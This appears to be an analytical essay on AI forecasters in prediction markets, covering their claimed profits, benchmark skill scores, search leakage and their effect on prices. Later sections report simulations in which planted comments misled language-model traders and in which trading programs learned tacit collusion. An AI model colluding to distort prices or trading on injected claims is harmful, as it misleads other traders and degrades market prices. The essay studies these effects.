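Companies make the most striking claims. A founder of Preseen, whose bots have also done well in some Metaculus tournaments, told the author of Astral Codex Ten that the company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The claim comes without account records, so it is unclear whether anyone added money along the way or how many other accounts or strategies the company tried.

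If the account is accurate, luck alone is an unlikely explanation. A trader without an edge who starts with $35 and never adds to it has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of ever reaching $2 million, however they bet. But Jia and Sun examined 1.54 million Polymarket accounts, and if that many unskilled traders all tried, up to about 27 could be expected to succeed. Very few people try this, though, and Preseen's tournament results are separate evidence of skill.

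Survivorship bias is a bigger problem for ordinary claims, as it was for claims about the stock market. If 100 startups without any edge each trade until they double their money or lose it all, nearly half will double it, before trading costs. A company's claim to have beaten Kalshi by 25% is therefore much weaker evidence than it sounds, unless the company announced the test beforehand or published every trade.

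FutureSearch has published its method but not a record of profits. Its program selects the most heavily traded of about 3,500 Kalshi events, removes markets where insiders or specialists probably know more, and takes the median of three forecasts for each remaining market. On February 26, 2026, its largest disagreement with Kalshi's prices was over whether SpaceX would make more than 12 launches that month. With two days left in the month, Kalshi's price was 6% and the program's forecast was 45%. The program was supposed to skip contracts that would settle within ten days, so this one was probably included because its listed closing date was later. The company recommends reading the research behind a large disagreement before believing it, and it planned to test the forecasts with a play-money portfolio.

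### How much money a strategy can absorb

Turning $35 into $2 million in seven months requires an account to double about every two weeks. The founder said he couldn't do it again because the easy money on Kalshi was limited and his AI had already taken it. He also said others with similar AIs were beginning to compete for the rest. According to Astral Codex Ten, a trader can often put only a few thousand dollars into a mispriced market before the price corrects.

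Cheng and colleagues found the same limit in an order-book simulation. Both profitable models could stake up to about $100 per market at close to the best price. As stakes rose toward $1,000, the models had to accept worse prices and their returns fell sharply, though MiMo's held up until about $500.

The busiest markets can absorb far more. River Markets, a company that routes orders to exchanges, bought 50,000 contracts on Kalshi and paid an average of only 0.11 cents more than the best price. Fees were the larger cost, at $598 for taking offers, compared with $155 for posting them. But these markets probably also attract the most competition from professional traders.

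Trading volume is a poor guide to how much money a market can absorb. Kalshi reported a record $3.01 billion of trading on one Saturday in September 2026. According to *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday* (Tupikova, 2026), longshot parlays made up 38% of that volume, but bettors had staked only $4.1 million on them. Each dollar staked on these parlays therefore added about $280 to the reported volume.

Research costs also set a minimum trade size. FutureSearch spends about 60 cents on each question, so at a profit of 0.6 cents per contract, a trader has to buy about 100 contracts to cover this. In the inflation market that Bürgi and colleagues described, only 105 contracts were available at the best price, and the next offer was a cent higher. If the 40-cent contract had the same depth, a trader would earn about 63 cents on the first 105 contracts, roughly the cost of the research, and would lose money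 on any more.

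## Which questions leave room for an AI forecaster

Because costs are so high relative to the edge, traders have to choose markets carefully, and so does anyone deciding when to believe an AI forecast over a price. The most detailed guide is TimeSeek, the test in which Lee and colleagues hid market prices from ten language models. It covers 150 Kalshi markets that settled between October 2025 and January 2026, with 30 each on politics, sport, the economy, science and technology, and finance. The median market lasted 89 days and had $35,000 in trading volume.

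### Early and late in a market's life

Each model forecast every market at five points in the market's life, once with web search and once without. The table gives skill scores against the market for five of the models when they used search.

| Share of the market's life gone | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi-k2.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.167 | +0.118 | +0.085 | −0.084 | −0.132 |
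| 25% | +0.059 | −0.022 | −0.095 | −0.250 | −0.401 |
| 50% | −0.136 | −0.311 | −0.344 | −0.373 | −0.955 |
| 75% | −0.165 | −0.579 | −0.595 | −0.510 | −1.018 |
| 99% | −0.829 | −0.942 | −0.960 | −0.734 | −1.334 |
| All five dates | −0.068 | −0.214 | −0.252 | −0.312 | −0.615 |

Four of the ten models beat the opening price. Only Claude still beat the price a quarter of the way through, and none beat it from the halfway point on.

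The models also did best when market prices showed the most uncertainty. Seven of the ten beat the market when the price was between 40 and 60 cents, and Claude had a skill score of +0.301. Every model did much worse than the market when the price was below 10 cents or above 90, with scores from −0.692 for Claude to −1.680.

Skill scores exaggerate small gaps when the market is nearly certain. If the market's Brier score is 0.020 and the model's is 0.036, the skill score is −0.8, although the gap is only 0.016. One can estimate the market's Brier scores because the skill scores for separate dates and price ranges have to combine into the overall ones, and a price near 50 cents always scores about 0.25. The market seems to have scored about 0.22 at opening and 0.07 just before closing. Claude's score was therefore better than the market's by about 0.04 at opening and worse by about 0.06 just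 before closing, and the late gap is too large to be just an effect of the skill score.

After the same conversion, Claude's gain was about 0.07 per forecast on prices near 50 cents and its loss was only about 0.04 on prices near zero or a dollar, but there were twice as many forecasts in the second group.

Over all dates, Claude trailed the price by about 0.010. Its forecast differed from the price by more than 20 percentage points in 303 of 750 cases, so D, the average squared disagreement, was at least 0.016. The formula for the best blend weight therefore gives Claude's forecast a weight of at least 0.19 in this sample, even though it was less accurate than the price.

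### How far to trust TimeSeek

Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals. If a model's forecasts typically differ from the price by 25 percentage points, luck alone would move the average difference in Brier score by about 0.02 over 150 markets. Claude's lead at opening is about twice that, which is weak evidence of skill because Claude was the best of ten models.

Also, 73% of the markets settled as No. A forecaster who gave every market a 27% chance of Yes would have had a Brier score of 0.197 and a skill score of roughly +0.1 against the opening price. Nobody knew the exact share beforehand, but a model that leaned toward No would have looked skilful.

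A market's price on its first day may hardly be a forecast. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) points out that on the play-money site Manifold, whoever creates a market sets its first probability, which is 50% by default and stays there until somebody trades. Kalshi's opening prices come from real offers, but sometimes from very few.

Leakage is the other worry, because TimeSeek relied on date filters to keep later pages out of its searches. ForecastGym found that such filters often let through pages that reveal the outcome, and *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found the same on other search engines. Google's date filter let through at least one page that directly gave the answer for 41% of 393 past Metaculus questions, and DuckDuckGo's did so for 55%. On 93 questions with leaked answers, a language model scored 0.24 with clean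 pages and 0.11 with pages that gave away the outcome or strongly hinted at it. With stricter checks, *OracleProto* (2026) reduced leakage to only 1.37% of the remaining search results.

Leakage can't have been widespread in TimeSeek, because the models did so badly near the close. But Claude's lead at opening depended entirely on search, as one would expect if a few answers had leaked. GPT-5.2 did slightly better at opening without search, at +0.125, which a lean toward No could explain but leaked pages could not.

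Other tests support the late results. In ForecastGym, the price beat every model throughout the last two weeks before closing, with no leakage to help the models. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) also found in Prophet Arena that language models absorb new information more slowly than the market as settlement approaches. The early advantage is plausible but much less certain, because ForecastGym included no markets more than two weeks from closing.

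### Subjects, and the uneven effect of search

| Subject in TimeSeek | Best model's skill score | Models ahead of the price | Average change from search | Models that search helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | +0.294 | 2 of 10 | +0.39 | 10 of 10 |
| Economy | +0.163 | 3 of 10 | +0.96 | 10 of 10 |
| Science and technology | −0.154 | 0 of 10 | −0.03 | 4 of 10 |
| Finance | −0.217 | 0 of 10 | +0.07 | 5 of 10 |
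| Politics | −0.376 | 0 of 10 | −0.08 | 3 of 10 |

With 30 markets per subject, the average difference in Brier score can vary by about 0.04 by chance, which is roughly the size of Claude's lead in sport. The effects of search are more believable where all ten models agree. In politics, GPT-5.2 almost matched the market without search (−0.005) but fell far behind with search (−0.484).

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, found that news can make forecasts worse. They gave four models 150 questions from early 2025, with and without news articles. The articles improved every model's Brier score in sport and worsened every model's in entertainment. One question asked whether applications to an academic programme called MATS would open in March. A model that had correctly said yes without news took MATS to mean the Mid-America Trucking Show when given the articles,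 and said no. Another model changed a correct no to a yes after reading headlines that US tariffs on China were likely to reach 150%.

The studies agree that search helps in sport, but they don't agree on a ranking of subjects. News made two of Karkar and Chopra's four models better at politics and two worse. Li and colleagues gave six models Polymarket questions without search results. Geopolitics was Claude Opus 4.1's best subject, with a Brier score of 0.102, and Claude Opus 4.6's worst, at 0.229. Both models answered the same 34 questions. Because the ranking changed this much between two versions of one model, it is a poor guide to which subjects the next version will forecast well.

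The trading results are also hard to use. Zhang and colleagues report that their models generally won fewer than half of their bets on politics and between 0% and 55% of those on financial markets, but a win rate means little unless we know the prices they paid.

Economic releases have had a better test. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four models forecast 16 US statistics every hour until each official release, from December 2025 to May 2026. The numbers were still unpublished, so the answers could not leak into the forecasts. The main score measures how well the gap between a forecast and Bloomberg's survey of economists predicts the stock market's reaction to the release. Repeating the survey would score zero. GPT-5 scored +0.004, and the other three models scored below zero. The models tended to beat the survey on housing and industrial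 production and do worse on consumer prices. Kalshi's prices have been at least as accurate as the same survey on headline inflation, so these models would probably have trailed Kalshi there.

Zhao and colleagues also simulated bets at Polymarket's prices, and all four models made money on economic growth. These profits are weaker evidence than they seem, because all 1,423 hourly bets that GPT-5 placed on growth in one period depended on a single published number.

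In politics, every TimeSeek model was less accurate than the market price, whereas the AIA Forecaster received a third of the weight when it was blended with prices from liquid markets that included politics. These results are compatible because a less accurate forecast can still improve a price when the two are combined. But an AI forecaster that leans on published election models will inherit their mistakes. In 2024, the well-known Silver Bulletin model raised Donald Trump's chances for two weeks and then lowered them. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that no market price moved that way and suggests that the model's faulty adjustment for the party conventions was responsible.

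### Conditions that favour AI

An AI forecaster that reads only public information can improve on a price if traders haven't used some of that information. This is most likely when a trader would make too little from the information to justify the time spent finding it. Suppose a contract is 5 cents too cheap and a trader can buy 500 before the price corrects. The trader can expect to make $25, which is too little for an afternoon of reading but far more than the 60 cents an AI forecast costs. Small errors like this can persist across hundreds of minor contracts, especially early on, when few people have looked at them.

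One trade from the live trial in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* shows how this works. In April 2026, Kalshi had a contract on whether the US president would sign any executive orders between April 19 and 25. Many news stories covered a new order on mental illness, and Yes traded at 66 cents. Gemini 3 found that the president had signed that order on April 18, a day too early to count, and lowered its probability of Yes to 31%. He signed none that week, and the program made $19.23. Anyone could have checked the date, but few people would bother for such a small profit.

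The information also has to be public and in a form the AI can read, which excludes insider knowledge and the sales data that ForecastGym's models missed. The live trial left out contracts on what people will say because language models had done much worse on these in earlier data.

The table applies these conditions to each kind of question.

| Questions | Room for AI | Main evidence | Strength of evidence |
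|---|---|---|---|
| Major sport | Little | Models came within 0.004 of the market's Brier score on ordinary contracts (Tao and colleagues) | Moderate; Prophet Arena found a similar near-tie |
| Minor sport | Possibly more | Fewer people study these matches, but tests of betting odds pool large and small leagues | Very weak; no direct test of AI |
| Economic releases | Some on housing and production, little on inflation | Live forecasts against a survey (Zhao and colleagues) and 30 markets (Lee and colleagues) | Moderate against the survey, weak against prices |
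| Politics | Little alone, some in a blend | All ten models trailed the price (Lee and colleagues), but the AIA Forecaster's blend improved on it | Mixed; the blend may partly correct prices too close to 50% |
| Culture | Little without sales or streaming data | Much of ForecastGym's gap was here (Tao and colleagues), and news made forecasts worse (Karkar and Chopra) | Moderate |
| Shares | Some on minor news about small companies | GPT-4's headline ratings predicted the next day's returns | Strong for 2021–2023, weak for today |
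| Private questions | Probably the most | No price to beat, only base rates and colleagues' guesses | An argument more than a finding |

### When to defer to the price

Lee and colleagues propose training a program to decide whether to forecast, search first or defer to the price. They didn't build one, but a user can make a simple version by adjusting how much weight the AI's forecast gets when it is blended with the price. The user can fit a separate weight for each kind of question on past forecasts, and give the AI no weight where there are too few forecasts to fit one.

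Complete deference isn't warranted even when prices are near zero or a dollar. Claude disagreed with such prices by more than 20 points in 81 forecasts, and the unlikely outcome happened in 16 of them, or 20%, while the prices implied less than 10%. If the unlikely outcomes traded at about 5 cents, Claude's skill score on these forecasts implies that it typically gave them a nearly 60% chance. The best estimate would then have been a little over a quarter of the way from the price to Claude's forecast. I would put less weight than that on Claude's forecast, because several of the 16 probably came from the same market and some may reflect leakage.

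When the price was between 40 and 60 cents, Claude was right in 81% of 68 such disagreements. That is much better than any result in the tests without leakage, so it is safer to assume a new forecaster would do worse.

If the AI disagrees with the market over a date or a settlement rule, a user can check which is right in a minute, as in the executive-order trade. If it cites no specific fact that traders might have missed, deferring to the market makes sense, because traders have probably seen the same news and judged it better. Deferring also makes sense in the last hours before an event, when language models have less of an advantage. The program in the live trial had stopped trading by then for that reason.

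Zhao and colleagues found that smaller departures can help even when there is no price. In a later test in July and August 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 working alone scored −0.080 against the survey of economists. A team of agents using the same model, in which one checked another's work, scored +0.020. The team departed from the survey by about a quarter as much as Claude did alone, and got the direction right 54% of the time, compared with 38% for Claude alone. Two months of releases are too few to be sure the team was really better.

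### Questions without a price

Most questions that people need answered have no market. The Asterisk article classified only 6,797 of about 194,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts as possibly useful to anyone except bettors. Contracts on health and climate have attracted few traders.

An AI forecast of such a question is now cheap. In July 2026 the blog Astral Codex Ten used FutureSearch's program to forecast whether a new project to end respiratory infections would halve the rate of colds in the United States by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and put the chance at 7%. Preseen's AI gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on the wording. Hiring a team of superforecasters would have taken weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars.

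The agreement among the three forecasts is weak evidence that they are right, because all three forecasters probably relied on the same facts, such as the more than 200 viruses that cause colds and 50 years of failed vaccines. Nobody will know whether the forecasts are right until 2040.

A cheap forecast can be valuable without being very accurate. Suppose 8% of a manager's deliveries arrive late, a late one costs $20,000, and a backup order that prevents the loss costs $2,000. If the manager knows only the 8% average, a backup is never worth ordering, and the average loss is $1,600 per delivery. Suppose an AI forecaster can identify a fifth of the deliveries that have a 28% chance of being late, while the rest have a 3% chance. Ordering backups only for the riskier group cuts the average cost to $880, saving $720 per delivery with a forecast that costs a few dollars.

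Results from prediction markets are only partial evidence that an AI could do this. They apply best to questions that settle within weeks and get heavy news coverage, such as whether a port strike will end this month. Published tests mostly leave out private questions. Karkar and Chopra started with about 10,000 questions and kept 392, dropping many because they were too local or personal. Questions about a firm's own plans also depend on internal documents that no public test includes.

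The manager can test the forecaster by recording its probabilities and comparing them with the base rate. In this example, the improvement in Brier score would be two standard errors above zero after about 280 deliveries. A large company might have that many in a few weeks, but nobody can test a forecast of a single merger this way. Testing on past deliveries is faster, but the forecaster may see the outcomes in later emails or updated files. The choice of questions can also reveal outcomes. If the manager asks in December which orders will arrive by March and scores only those already settled, all of them will have arrived, because nobody can confirm that an order missed the deadline until March. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends using only questions for which testers could already have confirmed any possible outcome.

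### Conditional and distant questions

Managers and officials often want to know what will happen if they do something, and markets are a poor guide to this. Suppose a shop cuts prices mainly when demand is weak. Its sales may well be lower in months with price cuts, even if every cut raises sales. A market on "sales if the shop cuts prices" would reflect the weak demand as well as the effect of the cut.

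An AI forecaster can be asked directly about the effect of a decision, such as a shop cutting its prices. FutureSearch added a feature for this after reading a draft of the Astral Codex Ten article. The answer is hard to check because the shop either cuts its prices or doesn't, so only one of the two outcomes can be observed. A company that runs randomised trials could test how well the AI predicts cause and effect in its business by having it forecast the results in advance. Metaculus has also offered conditional forecasts, but according to Asterisk, the intended users have not adopted them.

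Forecasts of distant events are hard to test because the answers take years to arrive. Market prices for these events are easier to beat because traders discount money tied up in a contract, but an AI that beats them may still be inaccurate. Small probabilities are also hard to test. The Astral Codex Ten author asked about a US–China treaty to slow AI development, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen gave it 2.2%. The two forecasts would get similar Brier scores, but someone deciding whether to fund work on such a treaty would find it more than twice as promising at 2.2%. The author, who supports that work, put little weight on either number because nobody has tested these systems on similar questions.

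### Whether chance sets the limit

In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained forecasters on geopolitical events, particularly if the forecasters work in teams and have simple software to help them. They argue that events such as elections have a high "irreducible error", meaning uncertainty that skill can't remove, and that people are already close to that limit.

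If people are already close to the limit of how well anyone can forecast, an AI forecaster has little room to improve on them. Suppose the best possible forecast for an election, given everything anyone could find out, is 70%. That forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.21, and a person who says 60% has one of 0.22. Even the best possible forecast would improve on that person's score by only 0.01, a difference that would take a very large number of elections to detect.

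But nobody knows how accurate forecasts can get, and the limit depends on what a forecaster can find out. ForecastGym's models gave uncertain forecasts of one album's first-week sales, while traders were 99% sure of the outcome. Superforecasters were much more accurate than ForecastBench's market prices, although on only 57 questions, so those prices probably weren't as accurate as possible either.

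Astral Codex Ten found no decisive refutation of the argument, but responds that AI systems have been gaining about 0.9 points a month on Metaculus's rating scale. If the trend continues, they should be well ahead of the best human forecasters by mid-2027, but if they level off, Kapoor and Narayanan will look right. In the most recent Metaculus tournament, a team of the best bots finished almost exactly level with the Pros, which doesn't settle the question because both sides would have expected that result at this stage.

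Their prediction is also about trained people with time to study the question. Even if it holds for elections, we can infer little from it about late deliveries or a $19 mistake on Kalshi, which trained forecasters hardly ever study.

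## How AI traders change market prices

When an AI forecaster buys a contract that is too cheap, the purchase raises the price toward the right level and leaves less profit for the next forecaster. If many AI traders do this, prices should become more accurate and harder to beat. But if the traders make the same mistakes, they could also make prices less accurate.

### Why some error has to remain

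*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) makes precise Fama's point that nobody would pay for information that prices already reflect. It argues that a perfectly efficient market can't exist if research costs money. If prices held all the information, a trader who paid for research would do no better than one who looked at the price for free, so everyone would stop paying. Prices would then hold no information, and the first trader to do some research would profit. The market can only settle between these extremes, with just enough error in prices to repay traders for their research.

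In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, a share's return has one part that traders can learn by paying a fee and another that nobody can learn. Those who pay the fee buy when the first part is high, which raises the price. Everyone else sees only the price and can't tell whether it rose because of good news or because few shares were for sale. As more traders pay, the price reveals more, and the advantage of paying shrinks until it just covers the fee. At that point, the variance of the return is e^(2ac) times as large for someone who knows only the price as for someone who paid, where c is the fee and a measures how much traders dislike risk. If ac is 0.1, the factor is 1.22. If the fee falls by 90%, the factor drops to 1.02, and the price reveals nearly everything that traders could pay to learn.

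More random buying and selling doesn't change how much prices reveal of what informed traders know, because it makes research more profitable and attracts just enough extra informed traders to offset its effect. Grossman and Stiglitz also expected little trading when information is very cheap, since traders who all know the same things have little to disagree about. Grossman and Stiglitz could verify these results only for one example, with a particular kind of risk aversion and normally distributed returns.

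### When forecasts get cheaper

A trader who pays $8 for a forecast, as Astral Codex Ten did, and has an edge of 5 cents per contract after trading costs needs 160 contracts to break even. At one thirteenth of that cost, or about 62 cents, the trader needs about 12. If only one market in ten is mispriced enough to give that edge, the trader must also cover the cost of the nine forecasts that find nothing, and needs 1,600 contracts at the higher cost or about 123 at the lower one. Many markets are too small for a trade of 1,600 contracts. Le found a median of only 127 trades per market in politics, the subject with the highest median on Kalshi.

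Cheaper research also lets more traders compete to profit from the same pricing error. Suppose research shows that a 40-cent contract is worth 60 cents, every ten contracts bought raise the price by a cent, and all buyers pay the final price. Ignoring trading costs, a single informed trader would profit most by buying 100 contracts. Two competing traders would buy about 67 each.

| Traders who do the research | Final price | Profit of each, before paying for research |
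|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 cents | $10.00 |
| 2 | 53.3 cents | $4.44 |
| 7 | 57.5 cents | $0.63 |
| 8 | 57.8 cents | $0.49 |

If the research costs $8, only one trader can cover it, and the price stops at 50 cents. If it costs 62 cents, seven traders can each cover it, and the price reaches 57.5 cents. Even if forecasts were free, spreads and fees would keep the price below 60 cents.

The 2024 election offers some evidence that small markets have more errors to correct. Six days before the vote, Kalshi opened contracts on 24 House districts, which drew under $250,000 in total. According to *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, FiveThirtyEight's model was more accurate on these contracts than Kalshi's prices, with a Brier score of 0.192 against 0.241, and trading on the model would have made money. In the presidential contests, which drew far more money, trading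 on any poll-based model would have lost money. FiveThirtyEight's House forecasts were free to read, but hardly anyone had used them to correct the prices. The sample is small, though, because the contracts all covered one election, and a national swing moves many districts together.

### How fast an edge disappears

Some of the best evidence comes from a stock market study, McLean and Pontiff's *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), which followed 97 measures that earlier studies had found to predict share returns. Returns from trading on these measures were 26% lower between the end of the original studies' data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. The 26% drop is an upper limit on how much of the original return was a statistical fluke. McLean and Pontiff attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who traded on the research. The decline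 in returns from trading on headlines with GPT-4 fits this pattern.

The most obvious pricing errors on prediction markets last seconds. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026) covers 3,042 markets on 173 basketball games in February and March 2026. A trader could have locked in a profit within a single market only seven times during play, and the median opportunity lasted 3.6 seconds. Linked markets, such as those on who would win and by how much, contradicted each other more often, in 290 episodes, mostly in the last minutes of games.

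Saguillo and colleagues had found roughly $40 million in arbitrage profits on Polymarket a year earlier. DL News reports that three accounts, apparently automated, made $4.2 million of that from just over 10,200 bets. The two studies cover different kinds of market, so they don't show how quickly the opportunities shrank.

Silverman, Popper and Patino, in *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, examined every Polymarket account active between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They counted an account as a bot if it averaged at least 50 trades per active day or made at least 1,000 trades in total. Together the bots made $131 million, mostly through 823 accounts that earned over $100,000 each, but more than half of the bots lost money.

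The finance researcher Joshua Della Vedova found that ordinary traders picked the right outcome more often than bots but bought later and at worse prices. According to Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, the more accurate traders were not more profitable, because they tended to buy after the news had moved the price. Someone who buys at 97 cents after a late goal is nearly always right but earns almost nothing. An AI forecaster that spends five minutes on research is too slow to compete for profits that depend on speed, so it has to look for errors that last for hours or days.

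Professional competition is growing too. *The House Always Wins, Even on House-less Kalshi* (Davis-Diver, 2026) reports that Kalshi has its own trading arm and recruits quantitative trading firms and hedge funds as market makers. *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* (2026) predicts that such firms will narrow spreads and add depth before they make prices much more accurate, but it tests its methods only on artificial data.

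Trading records don't show which accounts use a language model, so there is much less evidence about AI forecasters in particular. The startup founder who reported growing competition from similar AIs gave no figures. Some products sold as AI trading involve no forecasting. For example, in September 2026 the investing app Public began offering agents that turn a customer's own strategy into fixed rules for trading on Kalshi (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*).

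An experiment by Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, supports the idea that AI traders compete away each other's profits. More capable AI traders earned more, but a trader earned less if the group it traded with was more capable on average. Galanis also cites Sheng and colleagues, who found that hedge funds using generative AI earned abnormal returns 2 to 4 percentage points a year higher than other funds. If AI caused that gap, competition had not yet removed it, but the funds that adopted AI may also have been better run.

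### When AI traders make the same mistakes

Averaging forecasts helps because individual errors partly cancel. If n equally accurate forecasters have errors with correlation r, the error variance of their average is r + (1 − r)/n times that of one forecaster. With r = 0.6, this ratio is 0.64 for ten forecasters and 0.604 for a hundred, and adding more can't bring it below 0.6.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured how correlated the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were on 568 Metaculus questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people in earlier research. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because Spiro measured errors against outcomes, which depend partly on luck. If two perfect forecasters both give 70% to an event that doesn't happen, they have the same error, although neither made a mistake.

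Metaculus's community forecast was about twice as accurate as the models on the same questions, which allows a rough correction for unavoidable errors. If the community's errors were all unavoidable and unrelated to the models' additional errors, those additional errors still had a correlation of about 0.6, so the models did share avoidable mistakes. However, these models are now old, and they had no search tools, which might have led them to different information.

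In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had copies of a small language model trade on the answers to quiz questions. The last column of the table shows how many independent forecasters even an unlimited crowd would be equivalent to at each correlation.

| Forecasters | Correlation of errors | Worth at most |
|---|---|---|
| People, as cited by Spiro | 0.1 to 0.3 | 3 to 10 |
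| Different small models (Begin and colleagues) | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| Copies of one small model (Begin and colleagues) | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Three larger models (Spiro) | 0.77 | 1.3 |

A market of ten copies of the same AI model favoured the right answer 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% for one copy working alone. Using 40 copies didn't help. Begin and colleagues traced much of the correlation to the stage of training in which a model learns which answers people prefer. In one model, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Their questions were about common misconceptions, which probably made shared errors more likely than in ordinary forecasting.

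Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to agree more when they are wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. In that study, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. But Metaculus's team of ten good bots does better than its members. The bots' developers use different research methods, which probably makes the bots' errors less alike.

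Mistakes that AI models share matter more as AI traders control more of the money. On ForecastGym's Panama Canal question, for example, three models gave chances of around 50% when the market's price was 6%. If a price is the average belief weighted by wealth, models with a tenth of the money would have raised it to about 10%, and models with 70% of the money to about 37%. Anyone who understood the canal's limits on traffic could then have made a large profit by selling. But in a small market that only AI traders study, there may be no such person. Cheap AI could therefore correct many small errors in such markets but leave a few large ones.

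### Simulated markets of language models

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, simulated a market in a single asset whose true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. They replaced traders who bought and sold at random with language models that received an estimate of the true value. As expected, the price followed the true value more closely when there were more language models, since the random traders had no information about it.

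The researchers then gave every model the same eight comments in each round, all saying that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. With only language models trading, the price was five to seven times as far from the true value as in the baseline. Only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's trades moved the price in the right direction, compared with all of them when the comments were neutral. The test was severe, because the comments also told the models to trade on the lower value and no trader had a different source, but it shows how one false report could move many AI traders at once.

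Galanis tested whether AI traders could combine private information. Each of three traders received different clues, which together revealed whether a contract would pay. The typical market's final price gave the right answer a probability close to 100% in the two easiest versions of the test, 73% in the third and 50% in the hardest. To solve the hardest version, a trader has to work out what the others have inferred from one another's trades, which people also struggle to do. Newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better in the first three versions. In the hardest, their markets produced fewer prices that strongly favored the wrong answer and more prices near 50%.

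### Algorithms that learn to hold back

In the example of the 60-cent contract, two competing traders earned $4.44 each. If each bought only 50 contracts, the price would stop at 50 cents and both would earn $5. But either could then earn $5.63 by buying 75, so the arrangement is unstable unless the other trader retaliates. If the other competes again for the next two rounds, the trader who bought more earns 56 cents less in each round than if both had kept to 50 contracts, which outweighs the 63-cent gain.

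*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) found that simple trading programs can learn to hold back in this way without communicating. The programs knew an asset's value and learned by trial and error how much to trade. They learned to trade cautiously while the price stayed near its usual level, provided that there was little random trading, prices were not very efficient, and their own trades moved prices only a little. After a large price movement, which suggested that one of them had traded more, they all traded aggressively for a while.

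With heavy random trading, the programs traded cautiously for a different reason. An aggressive strategy sometimes loses a lot through bad luck, and a program may then abandon it without learning that it does well on average. Cautious strategies have steadier results, so programs are more likely to keep them. Every program then underreacts to its information, and together they earn more than they would by competing. Both patterns make prices less informative.

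Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, which the programs never made. That may matter in court, but the price is equally wrong whatever the behaviour is called. A bigger reason for doubt is that the simulations used a few identical programs, far simpler than language models, trading together repeatedly. Dou and colleagues show that the first kind of collusion weakens as the number of informed traders grows, so it is less likely in a busy market than in a small one where the same two or three AIs trade repeatedly.

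### When AI forecasters copy one another's prices

An AI forecaster that is less accurate than the market should usually stay close to the price. But if everyone does this, little new information gets into the price. Suppose every trader in a market privately puts an event at 40%, but someone buys for no good reason and raises the price to 60 cents. If the traders' forecasts give 90% weight to the current price and 10% to their private estimate, and they trade until the price matches those forecasts, it drops to 58 cents, then 56.2, and is still about 50 cents after seven rounds. With equal weights, it would reach 50 cents in one round.

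*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) simulates a market with one large, biased trader and others who partly follow the price. Prices in real markets can also stay wrong for a long time. Galanis describes a field experiment in which Rasooly and Rozzi randomly moved the prices of 817 prediction markets and could still detect the effect 60 days later.

Copying can also create false confidence. Suppose one piece of news raises a probability from 50% to 60%, and an AI trader moves the price to 60 cents. A second AI reads the news and the price and treats them as independent evidence. It multiplies odds of 1.5 by 1.5 and gets 2.25, a probability of 69%, although the price reflects only the same news. If the second AI trades on its forecast, a third will see an even higher price. A forecaster can avoid this by making its own estimate before it sees the price.

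Even if AI traders don't copy errors, they could change what a price reveals. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) models investors who combine public records with private clues. If an AI has already inferred strong sales from a company's reports, a private tip about strong orders changes its forecast less, so its owner trades less on the tip. In one version of the model, as advanced AI spreads, the price reveals about 13% less information beyond what the best analysis of public records could show. But investors with weaker tools learn about 36% more from the price, because it now reflects analysis they couldn't do themselves.

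In a separate simulation with neural networks, the benefit of upgrading to a stronger AI fell by 44% as more investors upgraded. Part of the loss of private information came from investors who kept their older programs but retrained them on the changed prices. Evidence from real language models is limited. In 50 cases, GPT-6.1 Sol changed its earnings forecast about 6% less than the older GPT-5.2 did when both were given the same hypothetical private estimate.

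People may copy AI forecasts too. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and found no clear movement toward the models' forecasts beyond a general movement toward the truth. But the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and its later measurement period began only two months after the launch, so it is weak evidence about 2026.

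### Measuring what AI contributes

If AI traders make prices more accurate, the AI's measured advantage over the market will shrink. In the earlier example, the true chance is 60%, and the AI forecaster gives exactly that. When the price is 40 cents, the market price's expected Brier score is 0.28 and the AI's is 0.24, for a skill score of +0.14. After seven AI traders have pushed the price to 57.5 cents, the skill score is only +0.003, even though the AI forecast is as good as before.

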